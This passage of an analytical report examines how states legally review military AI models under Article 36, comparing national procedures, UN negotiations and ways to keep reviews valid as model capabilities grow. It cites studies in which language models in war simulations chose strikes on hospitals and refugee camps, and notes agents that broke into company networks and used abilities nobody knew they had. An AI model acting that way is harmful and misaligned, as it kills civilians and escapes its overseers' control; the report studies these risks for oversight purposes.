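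Türkiye, which is also outside the Protocol, provided further evidence on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the UN expert group adopted its report. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that each state would conduct the reviews mentioned in the report "in accordance with its own obligations" and that Türkiye did not accept that such passages reflected settled customary law. Ukraine, a party to the Protocol, had told the same meeting that reviews were an "emerging standard of international law" and that the group's text might help to develop it. But an emerging standard does not yet bind anyone, and Portugal's delegate said that the group was neither codifying nor developing new law.

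The ICRC also argued in 2019 that Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions is another source of the duty to review. Buchan accepts this only for the narrower review before fielding, and he agrees with a scholar who calls it "fallacious" to treat the two duties as identical. Buchan's position seems better, since nothing in common Article 1 requires a state to begin a review when it first studies a product.

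The dispute makes little practical difference for the American and Israeli equivalents of the ministry's armed drone, because both states already review weapons. It matters more for items that are not clearly weapons, such as ranking software, and for whether reviews continue at all. The US reviews weapons under the Defense Department's own policy, which the department can narrow without leaving a treaty.

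### Britain

The British procedure is the easiest to apply to the ministry's model because the UK Ministry of Defence has publicly explained what it reviews as well as how. Its 2016 paper interprets "means or method of warfare" to include sights, laser designators, equipment for acquiring targets, data links and "software used for processing target data", all of which require legal review. The paper adds that novel uses of existing equipment may also require review.

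A model that ranks targets processes target data, so Britain's position on the question that divides scholars is close to McClelland's. The paper does not exempt software whose output an officer must approve. It predates language models, and a later government could interpret the phrase more narrowly, but nothing in the paper's wording suggests that the type of software matters.

Military lawyers do the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a think tank within the ministry that is independent of the army, navy and air force chains of command. One lawyer follows a project from early on, and a second must also sign the advice. They review the equipment at three points:

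1. when the ministry commits money to developing a capability
2. when it commits fully to buying a particular product
3. when the finished equipment enters service

The lead lawyer sends the draft review to the procurement team, which checks that the lawyer has understood the technology. This works well for a missile whose designers meet with the buyers. But a team that has licensed a commercial model may know little more than the lawyer about how it works internally, so the supplier or an independent tester would have to do some of the checking.

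When troops need equipment urgently, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later, so a targeting cell that wants to use the office assistant next week could get an answer by then. But testing a model on the kind of data it will receive takes time, and without test results, a lawyer could responsibly approve only a very limited use, if any.

Another British practice, the "non-review", would suit the ministry's paperwork licence. When the lawyers conclude that something falls outside Article 36, such as a new tactical radio, they record that decision for the procurement team and the government's files. They also consider whether the new item changes the performance of other equipment enough to require a new review of that equipment. A non-review of the office assistant could record that the lawyers had considered its use only for letters, forms and duty rosters. The intelligence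 digest might also get a non-review, but if a rocket launcher had begun to receive its targets from the digest, the lawyers might reopen their review of the launcher.

Legal review depends on the software reaching the lawyers. The three review points are part of military equipment procurement, and an office licence may never pass through them. Since then the British ministry has issued a directive on AI in defence, JSP 936, which staff are more likely to consult about an office product. Sari and Evans complain that it devotes only three paragraphs to the law. Three paragraphs can be enough if they direct staff to the right lawyer, but they leave little room to explain when an office assistant becomes software for processing target data.

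### The United States

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in a passage that Buchan quotes, requires legal review of "the acquisition of weapons or weapon systems". The passage does not mention means or methods of warfare. Lawyers in the armed services carry out the reviews.

The drone would need a review as a weapon. The case for reviewing the software that produces the ranked list of targets is much weaker, unless the department treats that software as part of the weapon system that fires at them. An officer's approval before firing would give the department a reason not to treat it that way. The department could still ask its lawyers for advice on the software, and probably does, but advice on whether an operation is lawful is different from a review of the tool beforehand.

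Software that itself does harm gets more attention. The Air Force requires its lawyers to review cyber capabilities as well as weapons, but its rules exclude software intended solely to give access to an adversary's computer in order to copy data. The ministry's cyber agent could both copy data and cause disruption. Under the Air Force's rules, it would need a review if it were intended for both uses.

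### Australia, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany

Australia's April 2024 guide to legal reviews fairly clearly covers the drone and the cyber agent, since its definition of a weapon includes software intended to cause harm. The ranked list is harder to classify. There was a good case for reviewing it under the older Australian instruction, which listed "targeting devices", but under the present definition it would be reviewed only if the reviewer treated it as a means or method of warfare. Australia's internal rules cover both means and methods, but that does not settle whether either term includes software that only makes recommendations.

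The Dutch and Swiss rule on sensors integral to a weapon would cover a target-ranking model built into a missile battery. If the model runs on a separate computer and an officer passes on its results, the two governments' "structural" test for methods is more useful. A standing order to fire at targets from the model's list would meet that test, but a commander's decision to consult the list once would not.

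Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation. This works well for a program written to disable one server, because the reviewer can ask what else the server does. For a general agent like the ministry's, German planners would still need evidence gathered before planning about how it behaves when it loses track of its task or encounters an unfamiliar system.

### The ministry's five uses under each procedure

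The table below applies these procedures to the ministry's model. "Stated" means the government has named that type of equipment or software as something it reviews. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the wording of its rules. No government has given any of these answers about a general-purpose model.

| Use | Britain | United States | Australia | Netherlands and Switzerland | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
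| Staff paperwork | No, but possibly a written non-review (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Intelligence summaries | Only if they process target data (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Only as part of a settled way of attacking (inferred) | Unclear |
| Ranking targets | Yes (stated) | Probably not, unless part of a weapon system (inferred) | Unclear | Yes if integral to a weapon (stated for sensors) or part of a settled method (inferred) | Unclear |
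| Steering an armed drone | Yes (stated) | Yes, as a weapon (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes, as the Protocol requires (inferred) |
| Cyber operations | Yes if the agent can carry out attacks (inferred) | Yes if the aim is to disrupt or destroy (stated by the Air Force) | Yes if the aim is to cause harm (stated) | Yes if the agent can carry out attacks (inferred) | Yes (stated for tailor-made tools) |

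The people who do the work, and the moment at which they do it, also differ.

| State | Who reviews | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Military lawyers at the doctrine centre | At the three procurement points and after any change in use or capability |
| United States | Lawyers in the armed services | On acquisition, and on modification for autonomous weapons |
| Australia | The defence department's lawyers | Before entry into service, with legal advice at each formal decision; also in service for autonomous weapons |
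| Netherlands | An advisory committee in the defence ministry | During development or purchase (inferred) |
| Germany, for cyber tools | Lawyers working with operational planners (inferred) | While planning the operation |

The procedures match on the drone and the paperwork, the two easiest uses to classify, and differ most on the ranked list. This difference can cause trouble when allies fight together and share targets. A British officer might receive a list from an American system that nobody was required to review. The British government insists on its own review even when another state has done one, and here it might have nothing to start from. Its lawyers would need access to the American software, or at least to test results, before British forces fired at anything on the list.

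All of the procedures depend on what the state intends to do with the software, what the software is built into, or what kind of data it processes, rather than on a model's general abilities. A ministry therefore does not have to send every licence to its weapons lawyers. But in most of these procedures, the timing of review is tied to purchases and planned changes. Britain's rule on changes in use is the clearest exception, and even there somebody has to tell the lawyers about the change.

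### The political declarations

More than fifty governments have endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but the governments that endorse it agree to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to make sure that they use military AI in accordance with their obligations under international law.

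The Declaration covers far more than Article 36 does, because its description of military AI includes payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and decision support. It would therefore cover the ministry's office assistant. But its commitment is weaker, since a legal review is only one example of an appropriate step, and a government could choose training or a written policy instead. The Declaration fills part of the gap left by US weapons policy, because the United States has accepted that software like the ranked list calls for some legal safeguard, though not necessarily a review.

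Endorsing states should also ensure that their military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", which is more difficult when they buy general-purpose models. A licence that lets every branch use a model for any lawful purpose does not meet this commitment by itself. The ministry would have to define the uses in its own orders, which would also give a reviewer a list of uses to assess.

The *Blueprint for Action* came out of the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, one of a series of conferences on responsible military AI. About sixty governments endorsed it, but China did not. It encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures. This is a reasonable priority because few states have any procedure, but the Blueprint leaves states to decide what makes a procedure effective and which systems it should cover.

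In 2025 the UN Secretary-General published A/80/78, a report collecting governments' views on military AI. The submissions show no common position on reviews. Australia ties reviews to the four stages in Article 36, while the ICRC suggests that states also consider reviewing decision-support systems that fall outside the article.

### The UN expert group

The UN group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has gone into more detail. Its members include the United States, Russia, China and other military powers that agree on little else about these weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt an autonomous weapon. They should also review later developments or modifications that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies,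 selects and engages targets or on its expected effects.

The draft said states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations", although parties to the Protocol are already legally obliged to take the first. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed this out in March and, wanting the whole section to become binding, asked the group to delete the phrase. Ukraine supported keeping the duty to review in the text and argued that it was especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not fully understand.

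In September the argument was mostly about how large a modification had to be to require a further review. Mexico and Belgium were unhappy with the term "substantial" in a later draft. Britain proposed "material", saying that weapons reviewers were more familiar with it. The Chair then used "material" throughout the draft he circulated on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The "material" standard is close to Buchan's test, but narrower than the one in Britain's 2016 paper, where Britain promised a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

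The measure covers development and modification but not new uses. A force that approved an autonomous weapon for use against ships and then sent it into a city would not have modified it, so the measure would not apply. A reviewer could still argue that using the weapon in a city is a new method of warfare under Article 36, but the group's wording would not help. Peru and others fought to keep the passage on modified systems, which is useful when a weapon's supplier keeps sending new versions of the model.

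The December draft also encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and to "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". Britain thought this was the most valuable part of the draft paragraph. Sharing could be particularly useful for commercial models, because several states may license the same one and could compare its failures without revealing their targets. But the commercial restrictions could prevent them from sharing the information they need for that comparison. Türkiye asked the group to record that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

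The December draft included a related paragraph, which said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. The Chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while a softer verb might have weakened existing duties. Under the remaining text, a state whose review found a weapon unlawful would be banned from using it, but the text would not say that the state should cancel its order.

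### Components and capability

The description of an autonomous weapon in the report that the group adopted on 4 September could also affect what states review. Aurel Sari examines this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated". The adopted text refers to a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

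Sari thinks that the new phrase may cover much more. A launcher is integrated with its missile because somebody designed it to fire that missile. But in a network of sensors, computers and guns, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next. A sensor may find the target in one attack and only confirm it in the next, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. Sari concludes that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might need a review under Article 36 simply because it *may* feed into an attack by an autonomous weapon. He is not sure that the group intended this.

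The Chair told delegations that the new wording meant the same as the old. But according to the United Nations transcript, he also said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, and that the group had rejected versions based on its design purpose or primary function.

For the ministry, this matters most if it has connected its ranked list to the artillery. The software might normally wait for an officer's approval but have a setting that lets the guns fire without it. On the Chair's interpretation, the combination would be an autonomous weapon even if nobody ever used the setting, because it could attack on its own. If the ministry removed the connection, the argument would be much weaker. The office assistant is not part of any such weapon, however capable its underlying model, because it doesn't operate together with one.

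Sari's reading probably goes too far as an account of Article 36. The group was describing one kind of weapon for its own discussions, not defining "means of warfare" for the Protocol, and states agreed that the description was provisional. But a government that accepts the description would find it hard to review the guns without also reviewing the model that selects their targets.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

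The expert group's report to the Review Conference recommended that states endorse the agreed elements and decide how the work should continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the September preparatory meeting, where the group's Chair explained these recommendations. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late deletions and wanted the elements to become the basis for treaty negotiations. Russia said that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

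The conference created no new duty to review weapons. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and JURIST reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. Because the group works by consensus, any one of the 128 parties can stop the instrument from becoming a protocol. Løvold adds that some delegations wanted the new text mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". If that view prevails, the paragraph on reviews may just restate Article 36 for states that already have the duty, while the others continue to follow their own policies.

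## Whether a review at purchase can work when abilities appear later

A legal review at purchase depends on a forecast. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja explain that a reviewer has to understand a capability fully and foresee its effects in the normal or expected circumstances of use. Range tests provide most of that knowledge for an artillery shell, which doesn't change afterwards. The ministry's reviewers could test a licensed model just as carefully and still be wrong a year later, because by then it might do something nobody saw in the tests.

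This can happen in several ways:

- The model had the ability all along, and the testers missed it.
- The supplier added the ability in a new version.
- The ministry gave the model a tool, a data source or a way of working that let it do more.

Researchers have measured all of these, mostly in cybersecurity, where a model's success is easy to check. Figures for targeting are much scarcer.

### Abilities that testers miss

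Testers usually limit how much a model may read and write during a test. They count this budget in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A bigger budget used to make little difference, because models soon lost track of the task. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported that this was no longer true of hacking tasks. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and solved some tasks that no earlier attempt had solved. 4o4 AI, citing the Import AI newsletter, puts the gain from a tenfold budget at up to 59 percent in AISI's simulated networks.

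AISI has since run models with large computing budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically understate what models can do. The effect varies by field, and The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

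The ministry's cyber agent can immediately check whether it has broken into a machine, so a test with a small budget probably understates what it can do. The target-ranking tool gets no feedback on whether a building really is a command post, so a larger budget may improve its rankings only slightly, though AISI's five fields did not include targeting.

Longer tests also cost far more. The Decoder describes a regular relationship, across 289 software and cyber tasks, between the time a human expert needs and the tokens an agent uses. A one-hour task takes millions of tokens and a one-week task takes billions, so a ministry testing whether its agent could keep up a week-long operation would have to pay roughly a thousand times as much as for an hour-long test. Evaluators can also run out of suitable tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the American evaluator first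 measured models on tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, so it has had to build new ones as models improve.

### Abilities that arrive with an update

AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the February projection too.

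At the older rate, a reviewer would have expected the tasks to become almost three times as long within a year. At the newer rate, they would become almost six times as long within a year and about 34 times as long over a two-year licence. The ministry's model would improve this fast only if the trend continued and its supplier kept up with the best models. But even a reviewer who tried to allow for future progress could easily have allowed for too little.

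4o4 AI gives another AISI result, from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 in February 2026. The best single run reached 22 steps, so a tester who ran a model only a few times could badly underestimate what it might do. Since the two models come from different companies, the comparison shows progress across the field rather than the effect of one supplier's updates.

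Progress at hacking is also weak evidence of progress at other skills. The update that made the cyber agent much more dangerous might leave the ranking tool no better at distinguishing an ambulance from an armoured truck.

### Abilities that come from tools and set-up

A model's performance can also change while its weights stay the same. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists careful prompting and access to outside tools among the ways to improve a model after training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI testing company Apollo Research has observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. The paper also cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agent tasks, the set-up mattered much more than the model version.

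The ministry's own changes to the set-up are also harder for outsiders to see. The supplier announces its updates, but a technician can connect the office assistant to an intelligence database without any public notice.

Changing how people work with a model can have a similar effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) compares two trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases. In the first, from 2024, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The second trial used the same model, cases and scoring, but the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined the two assessments. Doctors then reached 82 to 85 percent accuracy, against 75 percent with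 conventional resources.

The doctors' results improved, but a change in working practice could just as well make a targeting cell's results worse, for example if analysts start reading the model's ranking before looking at the images.

### What tests before purchase can establish

Tests before purchase show what a model can do more reliably than what it cannot do. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a trial clearly has that ability, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, budget and instructions used in the trial.

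Tests can also estimate how often a known mistake happens. Suppose the testers give the ranking tool 300 civilian buildings and it puts none of them near the top of the list. The reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, but the tool might still rank up to ten of every 1,000 civilian buildings as targets. The estimate holds only if the 300 buildings resemble the ones the army will meet in war. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to collect data that capture every aspect of a military environment, and they add that simulations cannot fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle.

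A first test also gives the ministry a baseline for judging later versions, but it cannot show how those versions will behave or what the model will do with tools the ministry has not yet bought. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) calls tests of whole systems "a requirement rather than an option" now that models increasingly act over many steps. If a purchase leaves the uses open, the whole system cannot be tested because it does not exist yet.

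### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how general-purpose models choose targets. Drinkall tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, without adapting them for military use.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a fictional air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes, and the rest were diplomatic, cyber or other actions without bombing. Five strikes were on military targets, five were on *dual-use* targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. After each turn, the program gave the countries a summary of the results. Drinkall ran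 90 simulations, 30 per model, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation, with 95% confidence interval | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
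| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

Six countries, each taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, could take 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were less than 2 percent of the possible total. That is still too many, because attacking a refugee camp is unlawful however rarely it happens. Dual-use strikes may be lawful, but each would need a careful assessment of the harm to civilians.

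Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past incidents, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a tester who stopped after four turns would have missed the increase. The region made little consistent difference.

The figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do. All three models are far behind those suppliers now sell, and Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also did not test human officers for comparison. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the benchmark measures whether a model will choose a forbidden target it recognises. The ministry's ranking tool seems more likely to fail by mistaking a hospital for a headquarters.

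Drinkall's method is more useful than the numbers. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and the gap between LLaMA and Gemini supports this. Successive versions from the same company may differ less than products from rival companies. Drinkall's 30 runs per model were too few to distinguish GPT-4o from either of the others on the number of civilian strikes, so the ministry would need more runs to detect differences between versions.

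### Testing the model with its users

Drinkall's simulations leave out the officers, whose decisions may determine whether a bad recommendation kills anyone. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing for targeting should cover the model together with its data, interface, operators and command structure, and the pace at which its output turns into decisions. A model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of outputs with seconds for each.

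Companies set most of their own safety standards for language models, and the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Shoker and Dorsey call this a testing gap. They say legislators have not filled it, because bills such as Illinois' SB315 concentrate on catastrophic risks that the companies had already identified. They want governments to prove, before deploying a system, that people can use it within the law.

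The trials with doctors support them, since the same model gave different results in a different workflow. Assaad and Dorsey give another reason, saying that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review. They attribute the problem mainly to how the Israeli military used these systems, which a review of the software alone would not reveal.

A defence ministry could fairly reply that no exercise can reproduce war. Officers in an exercise know that no one will die, and they have not been through three weeks of exhausting bombardment. If approval before deployment required proof of how people behave under fire, no tool could pass, including tools that would reduce harm to civilians. A more workable standard would require an exercise at the pace the force plans for, with the real interface and the officers who will use it.

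Testing of this kind needs staff who understand how attacks harm civilians, and the United States now has fewer of them. Shoker and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps forces reduce civilian harm. The centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. Shoker and Dorsey call this a cut of about two-thirds, but by these figures it was more than three-quarters.

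### The American timetable

The January 2026 order that put "any lawful use" into American AI contracts also calls for fast updates (Department of War, 2026). The department's chief AI office must arrange deliveries so that units can have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this speed as a primary criterion when it buys models. Officials must eliminate obstacles in policies, including those on "test and evaluation and certification", and a new board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute.

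In June, President Trump added a duty to test. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but also to test, evaluate and verify them rigorously. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this as a turn towards caution. The two documents do not directly contradict each other, but an official with 30 days may not be able to complete the tests before the deadline.

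So far the department has often been slower than its target. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that OpenAI's product had joined the tools approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. But after the dispute with Anthropic, officials fast-tracked a replacement for Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the change was nearly complete. For a state bound by Article 36, a replacement on that scale could affect every approval based on the old model at once.

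New uses are hard to track when a system has so many users. GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If one in 10,000 of them found a way to use it in choosing targets, there would be about 170 such uses, and lawyers would probably not know about most of them.

### Reviewing functions

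Scholars and officials have proposed several ways to keep a review useful after the purchase. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland proposes adding a *functional review* to the usual steps, to test each function that the targeting rules govern. The reviewer sets the standard each function must meet, testers try the function in different terrain, weather and tactical situations, and the reviewer then decides how much human control the system needs.

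The same test suits a model that ranks targets because the reviewer can run it without first deciding whether the model is a weapon and can rerun it after each update. The Australian Defence Force planned to try out the functional step over the 12 to 24 months after March 2024.

Copeland's approach requires somebody to list the system's functions, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. A missile's designers give it a small, fixed number of functions, but a general-purpose model takes on a new one whenever a user describes a task. The approach therefore works better for the ranking tool, which the ministry built for one job, than for the office assistant, which may acquire a targeting function in the middle of a conversation.

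Goussac and Liivoja widen the approach to any function that international law regulates "in any way". That would cover decision support without an argument over definitions. It might also bring in payroll and personnel software, because human rights law protects personal data. Weapons lawyers have no particular skill in reviewing either kind of software. Copeland's narrower list of targeting rules is a better fit for a ministry with few reviewers.

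### Reviewing again after each change

A ministry could also repeat the whole review whenever the model changes. This would deal with updates most directly, but it could require many reviews. If the ministry's branches had found 40 uses for the model and the supplier updated it every six weeks, reviewing every use at every update would take about 350 reviews a year.

The table compares this with lighter rules under three purely illustrative assumptions: a review takes two weeks of one person's work, eight of the 40 uses are means or methods of warfare, and one change in ten is material.

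| What the ministry reviews | Reviews a year | Weeks of work a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 uses at every update | About 350 | About 700 |
| The eight military uses at every update | About 70 | About 140 |
| All 40 uses, after material changes only | About 35 | About 70 |
| The eight military uses, after material changes only | About 7 | About 14 |

The first rule would require about 16 people working full-time, and the last would take one person less than four months. A ministry with several suppliers would have to multiply these figures by the number of models if each use could run on any of them.

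Even under the lighter rules, technical staff have to compare the old and new versions for every use to find out which changes are material, although they can automate much of that. A single update affects every use on the same day, so the work comes all at once. Under a 30-day deadline like the American one, reviewing all 40 uses would mean almost two reviews every working day.

Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, raise a more fundamental objection in a Lieber Institute article. In their scenario, enemy crews put tyres on their tanks and the army's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. The army may need to update the weapons' software within hours, but under its present rules a substantial change in a weapon's intended use or effects invalidates the legal opinion and requires a new review by one office at headquarters, which McKee and Colclough call a "single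 point of failure".

They suggest that unit lawyers write a first review, or that headquarters reviews the basic system and lets lawyers in the theatre of operations review modifications. Either would save time. But a unit lawyer works for a commander who wants the update quickly. The lawyer may also have nobody nearby who can tell whether a model that now recognises tanks with tyres also attacks tractors. The ministry could give field units a fixed set of test images and a maximum error rate in advance, so that the lawyer has test results before giving an opinion.

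McKee and Colclough also propose a review board that uses AI to screen cases and rank them by priority. This might work for sorting paperwork, provided the ministry does not have a model assess its own updates.

### Approval for named uses only

A reviewer who approves only the uses that testers examined does not have to predict everything a model may do. A new ability then has no legal effect until somebody asks the reviewers to approve its use.

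Such a limit is hard to enforce because some new uses need no extra data or permissions. An analyst with legitimate access to patrol reports can ask the model to summarize them one day and to pick the five best targets from them the next.

The model's output may also change within an approved use. After an update, a tool approved for summarising patrol reports might start ending each summary with a suggested course of action that no analyst requested. An approval that names only the task would seem to cover this. The reviewers should therefore also name the outputs they have not approved, such as recommendations to attack, and technical staff should search samples of the tool's output for them after every update.

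Narrow approvals can also put civilians at risk. A newer model might identify civilians better than the officers do, and a unit that has to wait weeks for permission to use it may attack without it. The ministry could review such requests quickly, as Britain does by giving oral advice on urgent equipment.

### Legal advice at each operation

Vestner and Borgesano write in another Lieber Institute article that experts on cyber weapons have proposed "operational legal reviews", which could extend to AI systems. In such a review, a lawyer assesses the tool as part of a planned operation. The target, the surroundings and the version of the model are all known by then, so the lawyer no longer has to do most of the forecasting.

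The number of targets alone does not rule out legal review of each one. A force striking 300 targets a day, roughly the average in the Iran campaign, would need about 75 hours of legal work a day if each target took 15 minutes. Nine or ten lawyers could do that in eight-hour shifts. The more serious objection is that if the model assembled the file on each target, the lawyer would be checking the model's own account. One target's file cannot show that the model gets one building in 20 wrong. Finding that error rate requires testing the model on hundreds of buildings before the operation.

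Advice during operations also depends on commanders having lawyers and listening to them. Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the US military's legal corps during the war with Iran. Whatever the review's outcome, a safeguard that relies entirely on individual lawyers is easier to weaken than a written condition that units cannot use a model until it passes a test.

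### What suppliers must disclose

The supplier holds much of the test data and knows about an update before anyone else. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) suggest contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose information relevant to humanitarian law. The ministry could require notice before each new version, test results for each category of target, and access to the old version for long enough to compare the two.

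*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US bill that suggests what a legal duty might look like. Proposed by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, it would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding the problem to be material, and incidents such as the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had already provided was still accurate and complete.

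The bill is about security, so it would not necessarily provide the information a weapons reviewer needs. A new version could mistake more ambulances for trucks without having a security flaw or doing anything alarming. With an update every six weeks, two versions could also be released and replaced between certificates.

Another weakness of any duty to report is that the supplier may not know which changes matter, since the ministry is unlikely to tell a foreign company how its targeting cell uses the model. Bruun and Goussac also doubt that companies have the necessary legal knowledge. They found few references to humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. Websites are weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know, but humanitarian law does not oblige most suppliers to employ experts in it.

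Bruun and Goussac conclude that states must be able to check suppliers' claims themselves or through a trusted third party. Small states find this hardest because they have little bargaining power and few testers. They could share the cost of a testing centre, since a test of whether a model recognises ambulances reveals little about any country's war plans.

### What a first review can still settle

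A review at purchase is still useful. Sanders and Copeland, who favour repeated reviews, regard legal review as a critical way to prevent the use of inherently unlawful weapons and to restrict other weapons to circumstances in which they reliably comply with the law. Goussac and Liivoja think that if a review finds the expected use unlawful, that finding should override any other advice in favour of the system. A first review can also give commanders some of the guidance that Buchan wants reviews to provide, and later reviews can add to it.

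A reviewer can reject some plans without knowing what the model will be able to do. An instruction to rank every adult man in a district as a fighter would be unlawful even if the model followed it perfectly. The reviewer can also set conditions that do not depend on predicting the model's abilities. Keeping the office version away from targeting data and disconnected from any weapon limits the harm it can do, however capable later versions become. Approval could also lapse after a year, or whenever the supplier replaces the model, unless the reviewers renew it.

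Abilities that appear later may also be improvements. If a new version mistakes far fewer civilian vehicles for military ones, the reviewers can relax a restriction they imposed on the old version. This is easy if the approval gives the test result behind each restriction.

Supporters of a single review also argue that most new abilities do no harm until a person decides to use them, and that this decision can trigger a review of the new use. This is true of the office assistant and the ranking tool, although reviewers may learn of the decision late. It is much less true of an agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal and may use an ability that nobody in the ministry knew it had. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so without any person deciding that they should.

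The reviewer should therefore approve the cyber agent one version at a time, and the cyber branch should keep running the approved version until the next one has passed the same tests. A ministry that holds its own copy of the weights can do this. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the ministry needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version available.
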